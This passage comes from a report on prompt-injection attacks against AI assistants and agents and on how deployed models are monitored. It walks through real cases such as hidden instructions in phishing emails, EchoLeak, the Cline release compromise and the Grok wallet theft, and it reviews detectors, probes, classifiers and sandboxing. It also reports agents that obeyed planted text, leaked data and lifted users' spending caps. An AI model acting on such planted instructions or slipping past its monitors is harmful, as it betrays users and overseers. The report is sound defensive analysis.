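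Zscaler called these results "measurable real-world impact", but they came from its own test environment, with no real money at risk. The evidence about actual victims is limited. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small amount the site requested. An agent could still have paid by card, which would not show up in the wallet. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent paid, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

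Other companies have found similar material. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team documented 22 techniques for building such instructions and what it believed was the first observed attempt to use them to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

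Legitimate businesses also inject prompts into AI agents. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to combat abuse of its services. Investigators can usually only infer who sent such prompts and why, but in this case the company confirmed both.

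### Instructions planted in email

Some phishing emails now target both a person and that person's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The sample message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the person and a hidden instruction for the assistant. If the assistant followed the instruction, its summary would present the message as legitimate or urgent, encouraging the person to open it. The attack would need the user to trust the assistant, but would not need the assistant to have any tools.

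Barracuda did not say how many such messages it had seen, and Mascellino's account includes no assistant that obeyed one.

Later that month, another email security company, Sublime Security, observed an invoice fraud in which the emails also contained an instruction for AI agents, written in invisible text. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company, sent mainly to financial controllers. The senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the recipients' own companies, invented earlier replies to make the request look like part of a conversation, and offered a 10 percent discount that was about to expire. This is good evidence of an attempt, but it does not show whether any of the messages reached an agent with the power to pay.

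The attacker's purpose is not always this clear. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes a researcher who found, in a phishing email, text that closely resembled instructions to an AI model. The researcher thought the text was likely an attempt at prompt injection but could not rule out that it was meaningless filler or a deliberate false trail.

Microsoft (2026) shows how misleading a count of messages with invisible characters can be when nobody checks why the characters are there. Its researchers searched email for one type of invisible character that can carry hidden instructions. Their first search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After they excluded these emojis, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily total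 later reached 2.37 million, and volumes stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

The researchers read a sample of the messages and found no instructions to AI assistants. The senders had put the invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words. One phishing campaign about business loans accounted for roughly 96 percent of the matches. Someone who only counted matches could have reported millions of prompt injections a day.

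These emails were still adversarial attacks, because many spam filters are trained models and the senders designed the messages to mislead them. Microsoft's own product flagged more than 99 percent of the messages using checks that did not depend on spotting the characters, such as the reputation of the sender and of the links.

Hidden text aimed at filters seems far more common than hidden text aimed at assistants. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reported more than a million retail-themed phishing emails that contained such text. IT Brew describes phishers who add harmless prose, in one case a love story, in a font too small to read, hoping that a filter will classify the whole message as legitimate. A source named Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work," after seeing a few dozen distinct cases in one week. Spammers were using innocent words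 in much the same way in 2004.

Security companies do not all use the same name for this practice. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect prompt injection" for hidden text meant to change a security system's verdict on an email. Another Sublime Security post applies the term to a phishing message padded with hidden text, which the company's product flagged anyway because of other signs such as suspicious links. Greshake and colleagues' definition would exclude padding that contains no instructions. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers of attacks in the same mailbox.

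### Flaws demonstrated in real products

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email and documents. As Sista AI explains, the attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could read the email as background, follow the instruction and leak internal data. The victim did not have to open an attachment or click a link, and saw no warning. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

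An attacker can also put an instruction in a bank transfer. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test their company, Blue41, ran while helping to secure the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to an account with an instruction in the description field. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description along with the other records and delivered a phishing message. A customer who has learned to distrust strange emails might well trust the same message inside the bank's own app.

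Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams demonstrated four different attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory.

One working input is enough to show that a product has a flaw, so these demonstrations support the weaker claim that attacks on these products can succeed. They are poor evidence of how often a typical attempt succeeds, because researchers can discard any number of failures before publishing.

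### Confirmed harm

Few incidents with confirmed harm are documented. Two from 2026 are notable because the companies involved described what happened, although only one is known to have caused a financial loss.

In December 2025 Cline, which makes a popular AI coding tool, set up an automated assistant based on Claude to sort the problem reports that users post on the code-sharing site GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* acknowledges that anyone could post a report and that the assistant could run commands on the machine where it worked. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a report's title and have the assistant carry them out.

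The assistant had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the program that published new versions. An attacker could plant files there to take over the publishing program and steal the token, a kind of password, that authorised new releases. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made the problem public on 9 February, when it removed the assistant within half an hour. But while replacing its passwords, Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

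On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours and found no malicious code and no stolen data. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines affected may be lower than the title states, because automated systems also download software and may do so repeatedly.

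The unauthorised release is certain, but prompt injection's role in it is less so. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown person exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. By Cline's account, the vulnerable assistant had been gone for eight days by then, so the thief must have obtained the token earlier. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says the tests took place on a copy of Cline's repository. Prompt injection is the likely first step, but Cline explains only how an attacker could have used it and does not include the instruction that one actually used.

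The financial loss involved Grok and Bankr, a service that lets accounts on X trade cryptocurrency by posting messages. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, an attacker gave this wallet a digital membership token that enabled transfers. The attacker then got Grok to authorise a transfer that moved tokens worth roughly $150,000 out of the wallet.

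CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker's message was a public post in Morse code. Bankr treated whatever Grok's account posted as an order from the wallet's owner, so anyone who could influence Grok's words could spend the money without stealing a password or breaking any encryption. Bankr's founder said that about 80 percent of the funds had been returned and that the rest was in dispute.

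People could have seen both attacks, unlike the imperceptible changes described in the early papers. An attacker could exploit the Cline flaw through the title of a public report, and the Grok attacker used a code that many people could recognise and look up. The attacks could succeed because no person had to approve what the software did next.

### Whether attackers need the methods that researchers study

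Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2023 that real attackers do not compute gradients, the calculations a white-box attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. They cited evidence that attackers use simple tactics to get past trained models, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against research-style attacks. For example, phishing pages got past a commercial detector with changes as crude as a blurred or cropped logo.

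The field evidence since then mostly supports them. The loan scammers split words with invisible characters, the fake software site used a plain demand for $3, and the most expensive attack relied on Morse code. None of these cases involved an optimised picture or string of text. Criminals have little reason to run a search on a graphics card if they can get the same result by writing something themselves in an afternoon.

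Sceptics also argue that many firms need not make robust models their priority. Perhaps no outsider would gain by fooling a model that a company uses to forecast stock levels in its own warehouses. Even a company with determined attackers may have other problems that are cheaper to fix. In response to Khan's disclosure and the unauthorised release that followed, Cline removed the assistant, stopped sharing temporary storage with the publishing process and replaced its long-lived passwords. None of these measures made a model harder to fool, but any one of them would probably have prevented the release if Cline had taken it earlier.

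Attackers now have more to gain from fooling AI systems. A thief gained nothing by making an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, but an agent with a payment account can hand over money, and one with access to email can hand over secrets. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a controlled test in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps. Google also argues that hijacked AI systems used to be too unreliable to carry out a criminal's instructions but are now capable enough to be worth attacking, and that criminals can use agents of their own to make attacks cheaper.

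Altered pictures have also become more useful to attackers now that AI assistants check images. Zhang and colleagues' altered photograph made Grok describe a death cap as safe, which a change as crude as cropping out a logo would not have done. An attacker who wants a picture to look normal to people but mislead the assistant needs something close to the methods that researchers study.

This reply is convincing about attackers' motive, but it does not show that they have changed their methods. The sceptics' point about simple tricks applies to agents too, since a prompt injection can be a sentence in ordinary English. That could change if developers get agents to ignore such sentences. The most resistant models in Gray Swan's competitions already required hundreds of attempts for each success, and attackers facing those odds would have more reason to automate the search for a prompt that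 works.

### What the records leave out and what they exaggerate

Records of real attacks include only those that somebody noticed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 2.7 percent of people working with a compromised agent identified the attack. If victims at work noticed attacks at the same rate, and nobody else was checking, there would be about 37 attacks for every one reported. The true ratio could be much lower, because companies also find attacks in their logs, or higher, because some victims don't report the attacks they notice.

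The attacks that come to light are also unusual in that they leave public evidence. Cline's altered release appeared in a public software registry, and the Grok transfer left a public trail of posts and cryptocurrency transactions. In a successful EchoLeak attack, the victim would have seen a normal answer to a normal question. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for assistants that read private email than for systems that act in public.

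Other errors make the problem look larger than the evidence supports. Much of the information comes from companies that sell protection. Zscaler's post ends with a notice that its platform detects the threats it describes, and Sublime Security lists its findings on a page that invites readers to try its product. Sista AI cites a survey in which 54 percent of organisations had "experienced or suspected" a security incident involving an AI agent. That figure combines confirmed and suspected incidents, some of which may not have involved an adversarial attack.

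Findings can also become exaggerated as other people repeat them. Google's post gave no example of an agent that had obeyed one of the pages it found, but AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, similarly exaggerated Zscaler's sandbox test. It states that the campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments and led to financial losses, but Zscaler had shown no such losses. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. For the Grok case, the AI Incident Database lists one headline that puts the loss at $150,000 and another at $200,000.

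These errors do not cancel out. The records probably miss the best concealed and most successful attacks, while the inflated totals consist mainly of attempts that failed or that nobody followed up. A report deserves more trust when its findings go against the publisher's commercial interest. Microsoft sells protection against prompt injection and could have presented two million suspicious emails a day as evidence that customers needed it, but it reported that the messages it sampled were ordinary phishing.

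## What the evidence means for monitoring deployed models

A company whose model handles millions of inputs a day can't have people read them all, so it uses monitors to choose which ones deserve attention. A monitor needs a fuller record than the user's screen provides, because people often miss attacks. Two monitors can fail on the same input, because some attacks carry over between models. Most attempts fail, so a persistent attacker usually leaves a record of many failed attempts, mixed in with a vast number of harmless inputs.

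### Recording what the model received

A useful record contains the exact text and image files that reached the model, the source of each, and every action the model took afterwards. A screenshot of a web page leaves out any hidden instruction that the model read, and a thumbnail of a photograph can lose changes of a few brightness steps. A monitor that looks for signs of manipulation can sometimes find them easily. For example, the three chatbots that compared two portraits all pointed to the noise once they were told that one portrait had been manipulated.

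With a full record, a company that finds one malicious email can also search for everyone else who received it. But the record contains customers' private messages, so the company has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

A service can remove some attacks before the model reads them, as Graves recommends for suspicious runs of invisible characters. In one of the encodings Graves tested, a two-word instruction took up 96 invisible characters, far more than ordinary writing has in one place. Single invisible joiners are normal, for example in the family emoji, which would otherwise split into separate people.

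Graves also suggests removing a whole block of outdated "tag" characters. That would damage the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain these characters and confused Microsoft's search of email for that reason. A filter could keep the characters where they form a known flag and delete them elsewhere. The company should also store the original text, since deleting the characters destroys the evidence. According to Graves, another warning sign is an agent that starts writing code to decode invisible characters.

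Hidden sentences written in ordinary letters need a different check. A program can display the page as a browser would, read the words from an image of it and compare them with the text extracted for the model. Any words that appear only in the extracted text are worth checking. This could expose hidden instructions like those on Saxton's fake council page, but not the visible instruction.

Many legitimate web pages and marketing emails contain text that readers don't see at first, such as image descriptions for blind people, menus that open on a click and email preview lines. If a filter deleted all of it, the assistant would lose useful information. Hidden text is therefore a better reason to check a page or email again than to block it.

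### Why clean answers and full logs are not enough

The Arena showed that an agent can take a harmful action and still give an answer that shows no sign of it. Even in a simple chat, an answer can look harmless to a monitor that has not seen the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found this weakness in an earlier Anthropic system that checked requests and answers separately. They replaced that system with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request.

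An agent's log records the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. People do badly even when they see one action at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so that figure alone does not show that users are careless.

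Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports a more direct test. Partway through each of 1,053 sessions, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. They caught the command 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

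Auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of asking the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the commands were obvious and undisguised, so the rate would probably be lower against a determined attacker. These caveats do less to weaken the result for users. Someone who approves a dangerous command when the software stops to display it is unlikely to find that command later among hundreds of others. A program should therefore read the whole log and show people only short extracts, each with the action, the user's request and the material the agent had just read.

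### Whether two monitors fail together

Suppose two monitors each miss 5 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.25 percent of attacks get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 2.5 percent get past both, ten times as many.

A monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its weaknesses, since laboratory attacks carried over most easily between models with parts or training in common. Monitors from different companies can also share weaknesses if they were trained on the same examples. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors of prompt injection, each set to flag 1 percent of harmless inputs. PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark, caught 95.1 percent of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1 percent of those in a second benchmark, AgentDojo. A detector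 from Horizon-Labs, trained on material resembling what agents read, caught 82.2 percent in AgentDojo and 37.7 percent in BIPIA. Two detectors trained like PIGuard could therefore agree on almost every input and still miss nearly every attack an agent encounters.

Monitors can also differ in what they observe. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate classifiers with an activation probe, a small detector that reads the internal numbers a model produces as it works. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. All three detectors were trained on similar data, so much of the benefit probably comes from the probe observing something different.

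Auto mode extends this idea with a probe that inspects what the agent reads and a classifier that judges what the agent is about to do. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It leaves out the agent's explanation and any web page that may have misled the agent, so neither can mislead the classifier. If a command would send passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can block it without identifying what prompted the command.

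In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the two layers fail independently. With both layers on, the success rate of browser attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5 to 0.08 percent. But the browser test did not measure each layer alone, so it cannot show how independent their errors are. Monitors can also be attacked. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher got past auto mode in three or four of every five runs in August 2026, although an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic had recorded no successful attacks.

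Transfer also helps defenders, because a company that finds an attack on one model can test it on all its others before criminals do, and can warn competitors. After the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave the full set of attacks to the British and American government AI institutes. Attacks that beat the most resistant models are the most useful to share, because they also worked on most other models. A company that trains its monitor only to recognise the shared examples may still miss new variations of them.

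### Ten million inputs a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 95 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless inputs. Each day it flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless inputs, so fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are for real attacks. If each alert takes two minutes to review, one day's alerts would take about 42 people eight hours.

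The same detector would look excellent in a test with more attacks. If 1 percent of inputs were attacks, about 91 percent of its alerts would be real. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) use a 1 percent rate to estimate costs, and note that this rate is close to an estimate for CVs but higher than estimates for web pages.

A second, slower check can examine only the inputs that the first detector flags. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless inputs. That leaves 90 real alerts and 100 false ones. But harmless inputs that fooled the first detector are likely to be unusually confusing, so in practice the second check may wrongly confirm more than 1 percent of them.

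Auto mode's classifier gives some idea of how much worse. Its first stage decides quickly and errs towards blocking, and its second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it raised the share missed from 1.8 to 5.7 percent. The third row of the table applies the same proportions to the example.

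A company can also limit review to inputs that lead to high-stakes actions, such as payments. The last row shows this option, assuming that these make up 1 percent of all inputs and include 60 of the 100 attacks.

| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check with unrelated errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
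| Second check that performs like auto mode's | 91 | 471 | 16% |
| One detector, high-stakes actions only | 57 | 100 | 36% |

Either change makes human review practical, but adding a second check means missing at least a few more attacks. Auto mode's second stage let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, compared with 6.6 percent for the first stage alone. No attacker was involved in those cases, but they show that a check that removes false alarms can also remove true ones. Limiting review to high-stakes actions leaves the other 40 attacks unexamined, including any meant only to mislead the reader.

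Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, a task with 100 checked actions has a 33 percent chance of at least one wrong block. Auto mode limits the disruption by returning the reason for each block to the agent and letting it try a safer approach.

### When repeated attempts give an attacker away

Participants in the Arena needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5. Even a poor detector has a good chance of catching someone who makes that many attempts from one account. If it detects only 5 percent of attempts, 200 attempts would set off ten alarms on average. If it also raises false alarms on 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs, an ordinary user would set off an average of 0.2 alarms over 200 inputs. A rule that flags any account with at least three alarms in 200 inputs would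 catch the attacker more than 99 percent of the time and flag about one ordinary user in a thousand.

That calculation treats false alarms as random, but some people set them off much more often than others. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of legitimate questions about computer security. A teacher who asked 200 such questions would set off about 13 alarms, more than the attacker in the example. Many alarms on an account therefore justify reviewing its activity, but not closing it automatically.

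A service can also limit the number of attempts directly. Auto mode stops and asks the user for help after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. If every attempt to leak data had an independent 5.7 percent chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 16 percent of the time, and at least one of 100 would almost always succeed. The limit helps a lot, but it cannot stop an attack that works the first time.

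An attacker who practises on a downloaded model leaves no trail of failed attempts on the deployed one. The Arena's reruns on Opus 4.5 suggest that planted instructions developed this way often fail when tried on another model. Altered pictures carry over to commercial models more often, so counting failed attempts is a weaker defence against these attacks.

Practicing on the target model itself is more effective, but it is also more visible to the company that runs the model, which can see hundreds of similar attempts from the attacker's account. The eventual victim receives a single email, and the victim's employer has no earlier failures to notice. The model's developer is in the best position to connect that email to the failed attempts, by checking whether text that one customer's agent reads resembles text from another account's failed attacks. If attackers use many accounts, counting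 attempts per account is less useful, but similar wording can still link the accounts.

### Classifiers and probes in use

Developers began publishing figures for large-scale monitors in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for jailbreaks increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. At 10 million inputs a day, the same increase would mean 38,000 extra refusals daily. The classifiers also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

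Activation probes need much less computation than separate classifiers because they read numbers the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their newest system runs a probe on every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier, then combines the two scores.

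Paid testers tried to make four successive systems reveal detailed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious breach means that a single attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Serious breaches found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
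| Separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Cunningham and colleagues also call the last system the most robust, but a single breach is too little evidence to be sure. At the oldest system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also varied between rounds.

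The refusal figure for the last system comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05 percent, half the rate in the example of 10 million inputs. Nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. On about 7,000 saved conversations from earlier testing, the best probe, used alone, missed only about 1.4 percent of attacks, but the attackers could not adapt to it.

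Kramár and colleagues report less favourable results, partly because requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model they prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
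| Flagged legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed harmful requests in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed requests that became harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed harmful requests reworded by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers sent Flash only the 8 percent of inputs about which the probe was least certain, the two together made fewer errors overall than either alone, though the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

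A probe's accuracy also depends on how it combines its readings. A simple probe that averaged them over the whole input missed 99.1 percent of harmful requests in very long inputs, because a few harmful lines barely changed the average. The selected probe avoids this by using the readings from the most suspicious short stretch. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods does much to stop attackers who adapt.

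### Detectors of planted instructions

The Gemini probes look for harmful requests from users. A prompt injection detector has to pick out an outsider's instruction among many legitimate ones, and it may score well on a test without being able to do this.

Kale and Vishwanath studied probes on six open models running AgentDojo tasks. Researchers usually test such probes on conversations that all contain an attack, comparing the moment just after the agent reads the planted text with other moments. But planted text arrives at predictable points and makes what the agent reads longer. A simple formula that used only position in the conversation and text lengths ranked an attacked moment above a harmless one 96 to 98 percent of the time.

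Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on the same moments without the planted text. The standard probes flagged a median of 80 percent of these harmless cases. They also flagged 98 percent of harmless notices in the attack's formatting. After the researchers added such cases to the training data and used a different training method, the rates fell to 17 and 11 percent.

The number of second checks needed for every million pieces of material fell from 315,000 to 74,000, or from 88 hours to 21 at one second each. A stricter threshold, set to flag 1 percent of normal material, made both kinds of probe practical. At that threshold, the new probes caught 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the standard ones caught 79 percent, a difference due mostly to the new training method. In applications not included in the training data, the figures were 82 and 80 percent. The tests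 did not include attackers who adapt to the probe.

False alarms from ready-made detectors can stop an agent from completing most of its tasks. Liu ran the fifteen detectors at their default settings on harmless material from AgentDojo. The Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of it, but PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent, including a message that said only that a password had been updated. Since most tasks involve several pieces of material, a system that stopped at every PIGuard alert would have blocked 59.8 percent of tasks.

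Detectors that raised many false alarms on the AgentDojo benchmark tended to do so on a second agent benchmark too, but the share of attacks they caught on one was a poor guide to the share they caught on the other. A company can therefore learn a lot about false alarms by running a detector on its own harmless traffic for a week, but it should be more sceptical of a published detection rate.

Anthropic's probes help more in some settings than in others. In its July 2026 tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. At least one attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 13 scenarios without the probes and in 4 with them. When Claude Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, the probes reduced the success rate per attempt only from 7.1 to 5.1 percent, and at least one attack succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios without the probes and in 8 with them.

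### Limits that hold when detection fails

Since every detector misses some attacks, a developer can also restrict what an agent may do after it has read material from strangers. An assistant that summarises email might be allowed to draft replies but not send them, or to send them only to addresses the user has typed. An instruction to forward an invoice could still mislead the model, but the assistant could not carry it out. Anthropic considers agents especially dangerous when they can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, so removing either ability prevents many thefts.

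The restriction has to last as long as the planted text can influence the agent. A model may follow an instruction many steps after reading it, or copy it into notes that it uses the next day. It may also pass the instruction to a second agent, and the instruction will look like a legitimate order to that agent. Auto mode therefore checks a task when one agent hands it to another, and reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the results.

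Auto mode also shows how a developer can restrict some actions more than others. Claude Code may read and search files freely because this changes nothing, and it may edit files within the user's project because the user can review and undo the changes. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Turning on auto mode suspends any earlier permission that would let the agent run any code.

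A sandbox, which cuts the agent off from the rest of the computer and the internet, gives stronger protection. Anthropic describes it as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Stricter designs can limit an agent more. In tests of CaMeL and Progent, the drop in completed tasks ranged from a few percentage points to most of the tasks an agent could otherwise complete.

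Counting completed tasks can understate how much a defence harms the model's work. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a finer test, in which researchers add a question to a document and give the model a job such as translating it. The model can answer the question, which means it has obeyed the planted text, leave it out, which is secure but makes the translation incomplete, or translate it with the rest, as the user wanted. A defence that deletes anything resembling an instruction would do well on a test of security alone, even if it removed the dosage from a medicine leaflet.

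The permission experiment suggests that asking users to approve risky steps works badly when requests are frequent. Approval is more likely to help if requests are rare and include the consequence, such as the amount of a payment and the recipient's name.

None of these limits protects a user from a false answer. An assistant with no tools can still say that a death cap is edible or that a phishing email is genuine, and the software has no action to block. The service can warn that it has not verified the answer or check it against a source the attacker does not control, but these measures make replies slower and less confident.
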